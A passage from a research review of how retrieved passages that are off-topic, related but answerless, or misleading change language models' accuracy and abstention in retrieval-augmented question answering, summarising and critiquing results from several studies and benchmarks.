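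The table gives the results for Gemma3-27B on TriviaQA, where 150 questions were easy and 50 were hard. Each cell shows the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Version | Document | Easy questions: correct / wrong / abstained | Hard questions: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Relevant | 92.4 / 4.2 / 3.4 | 52.5 / 35.6 / 11.9 |
| Base | Distracting | 79.5 / 15.8 / 4.7 | 14.8 / 72.4 / 12.8 |
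| Base | Random | 89.4 / 6.8 / 3.8 | 15.6 / 65.4 / 19.0 |
| Instruction-tuned | Relevant | 90.4 / 6.5 / 3.1 | 65.2 / 27.8 / 7.0 |
| Instruction-tuned | Distracting | 8.5 / 29.7 / 61.8 | 0.7 / 25.1 / 74.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | Random | 1.7 / 0.7 / 97.6 | 0 / 1.9 / 98.1 |

With a random document in the prompt, the base model still answered 89.4% of the easy questions correctly. The instruction-tuned model answered 1.7% correctly and abstained on 97.6%, even though the easy questions are by definition ones that the model can answer without a document.

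The same tendency was an advantage on the hard questions, where the base model answered 65.4% wrongly after a random document and the instruction-tuned model only 1.9%. Readers who want answers from the supplied documents alone would prefer the tuned model's behaviour on both sets of questions, but it would serve readers who want the best available answer badly on the easy ones.

Distracting documents reduced the tuned model's correct answers on easy questions by nearly as much as random documents did, but 29.7% of its responses were wrong with distracting documents, against 0.7% with random ones. The distracting documents include related, misleading and conflicting passages, so the figure does not show which type caused the wrong answers. The base model gave fewer correct answers with distracting documents (79.5%) than with random ones (89.4%).

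Llama and Qwen also lost accuracy, though the size of the loss varied. On easy TriviaQA questions with a random document, the tuned Llama4-17B was correct 38.7% of the time and abstained 58.8% of the time, while Qwen3-Next-80B was correct 33.9% of the time. On PopQA, all three models were correct less than 1% of the time. Qwen did best on StrategyQA, with 46.4%.

Yeh and Li print the instructions for grading the answers and for sorting the documents, but not the prompt that accompanied the questions, so we don't know whether it told the models to abstain. If it told them to answer from the document, the models that abstained were following instructions, and the base model may have done better because it was worse at following them. If the prompt left the models free to use what they knew, abstaining was a more serious fault. Yeh and Li's conclusion that instruction tuning greatly amplifies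 abstention fits both cases. Their figures don't show how often an assistant would abstain if its prompt explicitly allowed it to answer from stored knowledge.

Yeh and Li also measured how adding a document changed the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each token and passes from layer to layer. They compared the states at the last token of the prompt. In the tuned models, random documents shifted the final-layer state the most, and larger shifts went with more abstention. In the base models, this shift largely disappeared. Yeh and Li take the shift as evidence that the models internally recognise useless context. But it may only reflect that the model is about to abstain, because the final-layer state at the last token directly determines the first word of the reply, and a model about to write that the document lacks the answer has to be in a different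 state from one about to write a name.

In Llama4-17B, prompts with random documents had separated from the others by about layer 23. Prompts with relevant documents and those with distracting documents stayed mixed until about layer 35 and never separated completely. The model therefore seems to detect an off-topic passage much more easily than an on-topic one that lacks the answer.

Abstention mostly disappears when another passage contains the answer. Yeh and Li put one relevant document among three random ones, in shuffled order, and compared the result with the relevant document alone. On easy TriviaQA questions, Gemma's accuracy went from 90.4% to 87.7%, Llama's from 89.8% to 90.6% and Qwen's from 93.8% to 93.6%. Some losses on other questions were larger. For example, Gemma's accuracy on easy StrategyQA questions fell from 72.7% to 58.3%. When three distracting documents replaced the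 random ones, accuracy on easy TriviaQA questions was between 82.6% and 85.6%.

Yeh and Li also gave the models all 20 retrieved documents. Accuracy on easy TriviaQA questions was at least 90% for all three models, about the same as with a relevant document alone. They conclude that a system can retrieve widely as long as it probably finds one relevant document. That advice needs qualifying for hard questions, because Llama's accuracy on those in TriviaQA fell from 62.8% with the relevant document alone to 43.8% with all 20.

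### When random documents seemed to help

In 2024 Cuconasu and colleagues reported that random documents could raise accuracy by up to 35%. They tested four small models of the time, Llama2-7B, MPT-7B, Falcon-7B and Phi-2, on Natural Questions. The prompt told the model to extract an answer of at most five tokens from the documents, and to reply "NO-RES" if none of them contained it. The researchers cut off every reply after 15 tokens and compressed the models to 4-bit precision to save memory.

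In one experiment, researchers added random Wikipedia passages to prompts that contained the gold passage. When the gold passage came directly before the question, Llama2's accuracy was 56.4% with no random passages, 48.6% with one and 58.6% with 14. MPT's accuracy rose from 21.5% to 29.3% with four, Phi-2's rose slightly with one or two, and Falcon's only fell. With 14 random passages, moving the gold passage to the end of the documents farthest from the question lowered Llama2's accuracy from 58.6% to 35.3%.

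The 35% figure comes from a more realistic experiment without a guaranteed gold passage. Llama2 answered 18.7% of questions correctly with four retrieved documents and 25.3% after the researchers added 15 random ones, a gain of 6.6 percentage points, or about 35% of the starting value. Reddit posts and strings of random words also helped, so the improvement can hardly have come from the content of the added text. In *Rethinking Relevance*, a short version of the study, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) suggested that random documents help the model focus on the correct information. In the full paper, the researchers speculated that extra text prevents the model's attention from collapsing onto a few tokens. In support, they found that the entropy of the attention scores, which is higher when attention is more spread out, roughly tripled with random documents, though they did not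 consider this a definitive explanation.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the results and then changed the set-up step by step. They first ran newer models with the original prompt and 15-token limit. Then they put the prompt into the chat format the models were trained on, raised the limit to 100 tokens, and removed the five-token rule and the "NO-RES" option. The table gives accuracy with the gold passage alone and with 14 random passages added, with the gold passage next to the question.

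| Model | Original prompt and limit | Revised prompt and limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 60.9% → 61.0% | 81.3% → 78.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 14.6% → 67.9% | 87.0% → 85.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 75.9% → 72.4% | 85.7% → 84.4% |
| Falcon3-7B | 71.3% → 68.6% | 85.7% → 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% → 52.3% | 87.1% → 86.8% |

Under the original conditions, only Llama3 gained much, for a reason unrelated to knowledge. With the gold passage alone, 73.6% of its replies contained filler, such as a blank line to complete, followed by a note to extract at most five tokens. Adding passages made the model more likely to write an actual answer. Under the revised conditions, random passages lowered every model's score by between 0.2 and 2.6 percentage points. Scores in that column are higher partly because the grading accepts any reply that contains the correct answer, which gives longer replies more chances to pass.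 However, this affects both figures in a cell, so it cannot easily explain why the gain disappeared.

Much of the apparent gain from noise was a recovery from mistaken abstention, because the old instruction let Llama2 answer "NO-RES". With that instruction, the chat format and the 100-token limit, Llama2 still appeared to benefit from noise, rising from 54.7% to 68.9%. But 51.7% of its wrong replies with the gold passage alone contained "NO-RES", even though the passage contained the answer. Once the option was removed, accuracy with the gold passage alone rose to 81.3%, and adding noise no longer helped.

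Another version of the instruction told the models to say they were unsure if they did not know the answer. All five scored lower with it than with the version without that option. Qwen2.5 gained about two points from random passages under this wording, while the other four stayed level or lost accuracy. Mazuryk and colleagues report that the effect survives at higher precision and conclude that compression was not its main cause. Their own figures make this less clear, since Llama2 gained about two points from 14 random passages in the 4-bit reproduction but only 0.1 in the uncompressed run in the table. The case for deliberately adding random text was narrow in 2024, and little of it remains.

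### Mostly lost answers

Off-topic text can also cause wrong answers by interfering with the rest of the prompt. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, asked questions that depend on a cue, such as whether a "bank" is a geographical feature after the sentence "I am holding a fishing rod". When they placed up to five random Wikipedia sentences around the cue, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B dropped sharply. They attribute the drop to later tokens of the question taking in the word "bank" before the model has finished working out its meaning from the cue. Blocking attention to the random sentences in the early layers raised accuracy again, but blocking it in the later layers had no effect. The prompts were deliberate stress tests, and the questions were yes-or-no, so the model's mistakes were not names or facts copied from the added sentences.

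When instruction-tuned models get an ordinary factual question and only a random document to read, they mostly fail by giving no answer. Across the four collections, the tuned Gemma and Llama models in Yeh and Li's study abstained on 59% to 99% of the easy questions and answered only 0.3% to 6.1% of them wrongly. Yeh and Li did not record how many of those wrong answers came from the document. It is unlikely that many did, because a word like "Ottawa" remains improbable even after entrainment raises its probability thirtyfold. The risk is probably greatest when an off-topic passage contains the right type of answer, as when a passage about C. J. Bonaparte mentions Baltimore and the question asks for Julius Erving's birthplace.

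## Passages on the topic that lack the answer

An assistant model that reads an off-topic passage usually detects the mismatch and declines to answer. A related passage that lacks the answer is harder to recognize as unhelpful. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives an example. Someone asks which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. The passage explains that a 404 error means a web server can't find the requested page. It shares the question's subject and much of its vocabulary, but it doesn't mention a laboratory.

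A retriever would rank this passage highly, and the generator also seems to treat such text as relevant. In Yeh and Li's measurements, a model's hidden states for on-topic documents with and without the answer overlapped until the late layers. The model therefore searches the passage for an answer that isn't there. It can then answer from stored knowledge, abstain, or give an item from the passage as the answer.

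*Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a passage overriding stored knowledge. Llama-2-13B correctly answered who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital* when it had no passage, but answered wrongly after reading about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing a character called Cooper. By the tests set out earlier, this passage is misleading because it names an actor whose first name matches the character's, while the 404 passage contains no such plausible wrong answer. Most studies of on-topic text mix these two kinds of passage, which makes it hard to tell how much harm comes from the topic alone.

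### Answering despite signs that the answer is missing

A model may have information that the answer is missing and still give one. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters just before they began to reply. They took the highest logit among tokens that could begin an answer, $\ell_{\text{answer}}$, and the highest among tokens that could begin an abstention, $\ell_{\text{abstain}}$, and computed the margin between them:

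$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{answer}} - \ell_{\text{abstain}}$$

A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. Its sign matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, which pairs some questions with paragraphs that lack the answer; MuSiQue, which has multi-step questions with a supporting document removed; and KUQ, which has open-domain questions with no definite answer. On average, a randomly chosen answerable question had a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one 81% of the time, so the models distinguished the two fairly well. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in Qwen-3.5-9B to 41% in Gemma-3-4B. These averages include KUQ, so they are not error rates for related passages.

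Nguyen and colleagues traced the choice between answering and abstaining to about 5% of each model's components. Those that favour answering act in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. Amplifying the components that favour answering tenfold almost eliminated mistaken abstentions, but amplifying those that favour abstaining even a thousandfold barely reduced mistaken answers. A small classifier trained on the activity of these components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models at choosing whether to answer. The models evidently don't use all the information in these components when they make the final decision.

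### The distracting effect

Amiraz and colleagues used the choice between answering and abstaining to score individual passages. Their prompt contains one passage and a question. It tells the model to answer from the passage, not to use its own knowledge, and to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacks the answer. The distracting effect of a passage $p$ for a question $q$ is the probability that the model does not abstain:

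$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

In practice, the researchers read off the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", so the model doesn't have to write a reply.

The score doesn't depend on what the model would have answered, so a correct answer from stored knowledge raises it as much as a wrong date copied from the passage. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use it to compare passages for the same question, reasoning that a model's tendency to ignore the instruction to abstain should affect all of them similarly. Most passages scored as highly distracting for one of their models, Falcon-3-3B, which they found often failed to follow that instruction.

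The researchers tested seven instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Falcon-3-3B, Falcon-3-7B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The 4,700 questions came from Natural Questions, PopQA, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The researchers excluded any passage that contained the reference answer or that a separate model classified as supporting it.

Some of the passages came from Wikipedia through a standard retriever, sometimes followed by a reranker, a second model that rescores the retriever's top 20 results. Others came from an "answer-skewed" retriever, which subtracts the correct answer's vector from the question's to find passages close to the question but far from its answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rest. Each of these discussed a related topic, described a hypothetical situation with a different answer, mentioned a wrong answer while denying it, or gave a wrong answer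 with a hedge.

Among retrieved passages without the answer, the highest-ranked were the most distracting, and the effect fell steadily further down the ranking. After reranking, the passages in the top five positions were more distracting than before. Amiraz and colleagues argue that a useless passage ranks highly because something about it misleads the retriever, and that the same quality can mislead the generator. A passage that the reranker also ranks highly is even more misleading.

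The top results of standard retrieval were among the most distracting passages in all four collections, while generated related-topic passages and those from the answer-skewed retriever were among the least. The latter two methods aim most directly at text that is on the topic but lacks the answer. Of the four generated types, related-topic passages distracted least, and passages that gave a wrong answer with hedging distracted most.

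In one example, the question is which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. The related-topic passage lists films that used two other Willie Nelson songs. Its distracting effect was about 0.03 or less in six of the models and 0.34 in Falcon-3-3B. The hedged passage says many people believe, incorrectly, that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Its effect ranged from 0.04 in Llama-3.3-70B to 1.00 in Falcon-3-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. The related-topic passage still names some films, so a passage that names none would presumably distract even less.

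Retrieved passages probably scored higher because the filter removed only those that supported the correct answer and left in those that offered a different one. For a question about when the anime *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network (April 2005), the reranked retriever returned a passage about a later English version that began airing there on September 29, 2007. This passage had a distracting effect of 1.00 for all seven models. Llama-3.2-3B answered with the 2007 date even when the gold passage was also in the prompt. The passage is misleading, so its high score is not evidence that a shared topic is enough to cause errors.

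Scores for the same passages correlated strongly across models, and Amiraz and colleagues conclude that the effect depends mainly on the passage and little on the model. This holds for the overall ranking, but a single passage can affect two models very differently. The passage about early airbag patents scored 0.95 with Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.00 with Qwen-2.5-7B. Within each family, the 3-billion-parameter model was the most susceptible.

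### When the answer is also in the prompt

To test whether the score predicts wrong answers, the researchers put a distracting passage next to the gold passage. They called a passage weak if its distracting effect was below 0.2 and hard if it was above 0.8. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions with the gold passage alone, and the drop in percentage points when each kind of distractor was added, averaged over both orders of the two passages.

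| Model | Accuracy with gold passage only | Points lost with a weak distractor | Points lost with a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |

Weak distractors lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points and hard ones by 5.9 to 11.5. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 80.1% with a weak distractor and to 73.9% with a hard one. The 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy fell only slightly less with hard distractors, by 5.9 points.

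The table confirms that the distracting effect predicts harm, but it can't show which kind of passage is responsible, because the researchers grouped passages by the model's reaction, not their content. Since the related-topic passages mostly scored low, the column for weak distractors is probably the better guide to how much harm a merely related passage does.

### What retrievers put near the top

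How often a system meets a hard distractor depends on its retriever. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) ran several retrieval pipelines on questions from PopQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA and computed the distracting effect with Qwen-2.5-7B. With retrievers that match vectors, the top ten results contained at least one hard distractor for more than 60% of the questions. The pipelines that found more gold passages also returned more distracting ones.

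Cuconasu and colleagues conclude that retrievers return passages that degrade accuracy in more than 60% of test questions. This overstates the result, because the figure is the share of questions for which at least one retrieved passage would make the model answer if it were the only text in the prompt. Other passages in the prompt weaken the effect. When the researchers placed a hard distractor among weak ones, the model's average probability of answering was 36% to 44% with the hard distractor at the beginning or end of the list and 28% to 34% with it in the middle.

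The position of the hard distractor also mattered when the list included a relevant passage. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 80.8% of the questions correctly when the relevant passage came first among five and only weak distractors followed. Accuracy fell to 75.1% with a hard distractor in third place and to 72.9% with one in fifth place, next to the question. Gu and colleagues found a related pattern in the much smaller nanochat, which was least accurate when the answer passage was between useless ones.

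Cuconasu and colleagues found that rearranging search results to exploit these differences did not improve accuracy. With the top five results of their strongest pipeline, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 71.0% with the passages in random order and 71.7% with the best-ranked passages in the model's preferred positions, which was not a significant difference. Relevant and highly distracting passages both tend to rank near the top, so an order that puts relevant passages in favourable positions usually puts distracting ones there too.

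A stronger retriever still helps overall. Given the top five results in ranked order, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 51.2% with BM25, a keyword-matching method, and 68.5% with vector retrieval and reranking. The stronger retriever returned more passages containing the answer, and these helped far more than the additional hard distractors hurt.

### When nothing in the prompt answers the question

Errors are more common when the search finds no gold passage. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define a context as sufficient if one can construct a plausible answer to the question from it. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a false passage can be sufficient. Insufficient contexts include incomplete, inconclusive and contradictory ones. For example, the fact that Bob's mother was born in New York is insufficient on its own to answer where Bob was born.

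The researchers labelled 115 difficult examples by hand. The context often named an entity from the question, but it was insufficient in 52 of the examples. The table shows how many of these 52 each of five models answered correctly, abstained on or answered wrongly.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 26 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 32 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 28 | 19 |
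| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4 | 38 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 5 | 29 | 18 |

All five models abstained on at least half of the questions, but they answered between 15% (GPT-4o) and 40% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrongly. The models are from 2024 and the sample is small, so the ranking means little. The proportions are similar to those for Yeh and Li's tuned Gemma3-27B with distracting documents.

Joren and colleagues also report that adding retrieved text made models abstain less overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, since many of the contexts contained the answer. More worryingly, Rashtchian and Juan, two of the same researchers, report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without any context and 66.1% with insufficient context. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the text, because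 the first figure covers all the questions and the second covers only those with insufficient context, which may be harder questions.

Explicit instructions to abstain only partly work. In *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro batches of whole Wikipedia pages and told it to say so if the answer was not in the context. On batches without a relevant page, it gave a false answer 54.3% of the time. Adding up to eight worked examples, half of them showing a correct abstention, did not significantly improve this. A large batch may contain an answer on a page that nobody labelled as relevant, so the true error rate could be somewhat lower.

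Fine-tuning a model to abstain has also had poor results. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a fifth of the answers. The original model abstained on 11.8% of MuSiQue questions. After training, it abstained on 1.2% or 2.2%, depending on how the researchers chose which answers to replace.

Training a model to answer despite distracting passages worked better. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions from Natural Questions, each with five passages that included the most distracting ones they could find. Half of the training prompts had no relevant passage. On TriviaQA prompts without a relevant passage, the model's accuracy rose from 39.8% to 68.9%. Training on ordinary search results raised it to only 56.8%. The model can't have learned the TriviaQA answers from 800 unrelated examples, so it must already have stored many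 of them. The passages, or the instruction to answer from them, had kept it from using that stored knowledge.

Gu and colleagues observed a similar but smaller loss in nanochat, whose accuracy on SQuAD fell from 16.9% to 15.4% when it was given a single useless passage.

For some questions, no search is likely to find a passage that states the answer. One example, from StrategyQA, is whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift an adult black rhinoceros. A page about the actor or the animal has at most part of the information needed. Yoran and colleagues found that the top Google result lowered Llama-2-13B's accuracy on StrategyQA and on Fermi, a set of estimation problems, although retrieval helped on more direct questions.

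### Topic or length

Every added passage also makes the prompt longer, which can lower accuracy whatever the topic. *MUDDLE* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of topic, using 270 questions about 85 long documents. Each question comes with its source document alone, with two or four extra documents on the same topic, or with two or four random ones. The random documents are on-topic distractors for other questions, so both groups have the same origin and similar page counts. The prompt tells the models to reply "Not answerable" if the documents do not contain the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

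| Model | Source only | Two on topic | Two random | Four on topic | Four random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

Two on-topic documents lowered gpt-5-mini's accuracy by 3.0 points more than two random ones did, and four lowered it by 4.1 points more than four random ones. The difference was statistically significant when the two-document and four-document results were pooled (p = 0.016). The other models were less consistent. Gemini did slightly better with on-topic documents than with random ones when there were four, and Grok did slightly better when there were two.

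The extra harm from on-topic documents is therefore small, and some of it may have other causes. With two extra documents, the median on-topic prompt was about 278,000 characters long, against 251,000 for off-topic prompts. Each result also comes from a single run. The benchmark's builders checked that the added documents didn't contain the answer, but a financial report similar to the source may well include a figure that looks like the answer, which would make the report misleading. The scoring counts refusals as errors, so the results don't show whether the models took figures from the wrong documents or refused to answer.

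*Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, found a gap of similar size with short passages and smaller models. It added different kinds of text to prompts that already contained the gold passage. Averaged over seven datasets, on-topic text without the answer lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Llama3-8B and 2.8 for Qwen2-7B. Off-topic text raised it by 2.2 and 0.1 points, so on-topic text did about three points worse than off-topic text in both models. False text lowered accuracy by 41.0 and 52.5 points. The questions were multiple choice, with two false answers among the options, which may have made the false text more harmful than it would be with open questions. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that text on the same topic does little harm compared with text that gives a wrong answer.

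### When a related passage helps

A related passage can also improve an answer by showing what kind of answer the question needs. In Niu and colleagues' tests, the same kind of fact about a different subject made the correct token more probable, as in the Argentina example.

Joren and colleagues note that an insufficient context can also help by clearing up an ambiguity in the question or by supplying one step of a longer chain of reasoning. One of their questions asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The context lists the film's actresses but not their television roles. A model that knows the series can use the list to identify the actress and then recall her role, even if it might not have been able to answer from memory alone.

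Across the three main datasets, the strongest models correctly answered roughly 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Many of these answers came from knowledge the models already had, and some came from lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions or mistakes in the automatic labelling. But the models still gave many correct answers after the researchers removed the questions the models could answer without any context. On the 52 hand-labelled examples, which the researchers had chosen to depend on the context, the models answered only 8% to 23% correctly.

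Higher accuracy with a related passage doesn't always mean that the topic helped. In tests by Wu and colleagues, on-topic text raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on Bamboogle, a set of two-step questions, from 87.2% to 93.6%, but off-topic text raised it to the same figure. On-topic text lowered Qwen2-7B's accuracy on the same questions by 2.4 points.

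## Passages that invite a wrong inference

A passage that only shares the question's topic gives a model little basis for a specific mistake. A misleading passage contains a candidate answer and links it to the question's subject, so one false inference leads to a wrong answer. For example, one of the passages about Julius Erving recalls a memorable game he played in Baltimore but doesn't mention his birth. A model asked for the city where he was born could wrongly infer that it was Baltimore.

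Each of these passages differs from its question in one detail, which the model overlooks. The Baltimore passage is about the right person, but it describes playing in the city rather than being born there. The passage about the first child of Lincoln's parents describes a birth, but the wrong person's. The passage about California's minimum wage covers 2016, while the question is about 2015. Because the other details match, a quick reading finds mostly agreement.

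### Denials, hedges, hypotheticals and true facts

A passage that denies a wrong answer can still lead a model to give that answer. In an example from Amiraz and colleagues, the passage mentioned earlier denies that the song "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. It says that the film's themes of truck driving and life on the road seemed to match the song, then calls the connection a popular misconception. The researchers put it after a correct passage, which describes how the executive producer of *Honeysuckle Rose* approached Willie Nelson about writing the song for that film. Falcon-3-3B answered "Smokey and the Bandit II".

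A denial has to name the answer it denies. This passage mentions the film next to the song's title and gives a reason to associate the two, while only a few words mark the association as false. A model that picks up the association but misses those words will give the denied answer. This is a guess, because the researchers did not examine the model's internals for this example. Falcon-3-3B is also small and poor at abstaining. Llama-3.3-70B was very likely to abstain when given only this passage, so a stronger model can evidently read a plain denial correctly.

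A hedged claim presents the wrong answer as possible, as in the passage suggesting that the builders of the Pyramids may have used a sloping embankment. When the prompt asks for "a single concise answer", as it did in the tests with a gold passage, the model must drop the hedge or take its answer from elsewhere. Hedged passages have a high distracting effect partly because of how the effect is defined, since a model told to answer from the passage can reasonably treat a hedged claim as an answer.

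Hypothetical passages describe a setting in which the answer would be different. Amiraz and colleagues give the example of a passage saying that couples in ancient Rome would go on a week-long hunting trip, for a question about the traditional fifth-anniversary gift. The reader has to distinguish the Roman custom from the modern one. However, a different setting is not enough to mislead a model. When asked when *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, Llama-3.2-3B correctly answered April 2005. It had the gold passage and a hypothetical passage about Asian broadcasters negotiating for the series in 2003, a year that was for a different event and different broadcasters.

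Some of the most effective misleading passages are true and come from ordinary sources. Qwen-2.5-7B was asked when the first airbag was put in a car. It received a gold passage placing the first commercial airbags in the 1970s, followed by a passage from the same Wikipedia article about the Porsche 944 Turbo, which in 1987 became the first car with driver and passenger airbags as standard equipment. The model answered 1987 and named the Porsche. The second passage contains "first", "car", "airbags" and a year, so the model only had to drop the qualifications "driver and passenger" and "as standard equipment" to reach its answer.

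### Three levels of relatedness

The 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, the source of the Erving passages, tested how much the link between subject and candidate matters. The researchers recorded each model's closed-book answers to questions from PopQA and EntityQuestions, a similar collection, and kept only the questions that the model answered consistently. Some of these answers were wrong, so the test measures whether a passage changes an answer, and a changed answer is not always a new error.

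The passages had the three levels of relatedness described earlier, which the study calls unrelated, partially related and related. For the related level, GPT-4 Turbo wrote three kinds of misleading passage. The first connects the subject directly with the candidate, as in the example of the Baltimore game. The second compares Erving with C. J. Bonaparte, who was born in Baltimore, and the third is an invented anecdote about the two men. The instructions forbade the model to claim or hint that Erving was, or was not, born in Baltimore.

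The researchers used whichever version a standard retriever scored as closest to the question. These passages scored about as high as the top-ranked Wikipedia passages, so a real search could easily return similar text.

Each prompt contained one passage and three options in random order: the model's own answer, the wrong candidate and "I'm not sure". The misrepresentation ratio is the share of questions on which the model chose the wrong candidate, and the uncertainty ratio is the share on which it chose "I'm not sure". The table gives both ratios for PopQA, in percent.

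| Model | Wrong candidate: unrelated | Wrong candidate: partially related | Wrong candidate: related | Unsure: unrelated | Unsure: partially related | Unsure: related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.2 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 15.3 | 9.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 72.3 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 5.3 | 5.9 | 10.3 | 74.2 | 58.8 | 45.3 |
| Llama2-7B | 72.2 | 85.1 | 83.5 | 5.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

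An explicit link raised the misrepresentation ratio from 5.5% to 22.5% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and roughly doubled it in GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro. On EntityQuestions, these three models chose the wrong candidate in 3.3% to 4.9% of cases when the passages were unrelated and in 9.5% to 11.9% when they were related.

Related but misleading passages led to more wrong answers than unrelated ones, but also to fewer unsure replies, which complicates the comparison. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose "I'm not sure" for 72.3% of questions with an unrelated passage and 28.3% with a related one. In a sample of its replies to unrelated passages, the usual reason was that the passage gave no details about the question. Subtracting the percentages of wrong and unsure answers from 100 shows that the model kept its own stored answer for 49.2% of questions with related passages and 22.2% with unrelated ones.

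Leaving out the "I'm not sure" replies separates the two effects. When related passages replaced unrelated ones, the wrong candidate's share of the remaining replies rose from 20% to 31% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 9% to 17% in GPT-4 Turbo, but went from 21% to 19% in Gemini Pro. Gemini's misrepresentation ratio was therefore higher because it was readier to answer, with no sign that its preference for the wrong candidate grew stronger.

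The options also made the test harder than an open question, because they showed the model the wrong candidate a second time. In a later test, each prompt contained three misleading passages and one that supported the model's own answer. Llama2-7B gave the wrong candidate on 42.4% of PopQA questions with options and 14.1% without them. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 5.5% and 2.7%.

One question was who wrote the screenplay for *The Man*. Several passages compared the film with *The Best Man*, which Gore Vidal wrote. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose Vidal when given a list of options, but when the question was open-ended it answered Jim Piddock, as it had without any passages. When asked whether it was true that Vidal wrote *The Man*, it replied that there wasn't enough information.

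### A wrong answer with reasons

Models typically err by giving a specific wrong answer that appears in the passage, often with an argument to support it. Wu and colleagues show GPT-3.5 Turbo giving such an argument about who founded Åkerö Castle in Sweden. The correct answer is Carl Gustaf Tessin. Without any passages, the model answered Axel Oxenstierna. The misleading passages were about Carl Gustaf Wrangel, a field marshal who founded a different castle, Gripenberg.

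Without step-by-step reasoning, the model still answered Oxenstierna. When told to think step by step, it described Wrangel as a prominent noble who had helped develop many estates and castles. It rejected Oxenstierna because the text said he had built the castle, not founded it, and Tessin because he had bought the estate much later. It concluded that Wrangel was the founder, although no passage credited him with any part in Åkerö. The model applied a stricter standard of evidence to the other two men than to Wrangel, whom it accepted because of his general association with estates and castles.

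In tests with seven passages, five of them distracting, step-by-step reasoning made GPT-3.5 Turbo choose the wrong candidate more often. Worked examples that labeled passages as relevant or irrelevant also increased its errors, and telling it to ignore irrelevant information helped only slightly. Training was more effective. On 100 questions with related passages, a version of Llama2-13B trained to resist irrelevant text chose the wrong candidate 25 times, compared with 61 for the original.

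### Later models and NoisyBench

All four models that Wu and colleagues tested are obsolete, and later models were given different tests, so the results can be compared only roughly. The true but out-of-scope passages in *MisleadQA*, described earlier, moved newer open-weight models to the wrong value in 29.3% of cases, which suggests that misleading text still affects better models. *Lost in the Noise* offers broader evidence from models that reason at length before they answer, though its passages are less uniform.

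Its benchmark, NoisyBench, has 2,766 questions from eleven datasets. Three cover question answering from retrieved documents, three cover reasoning in mathematics, science and logic, three cover social bias and a model's statements about itself, and two require the model to use tools as a customer-service agent. Each question appears in four settings: alone, with random documents, with a random chat history, and with "hard negatives" that resemble the question. The table gives average scores, with the relative fall in brackets.

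| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat history | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 (−9.0%) | 62.5 (−19.6%) | 48.0 (−38.3%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 (−25.3%) | 59.4 (−17.9%) | 47.6 (−34.2%) |
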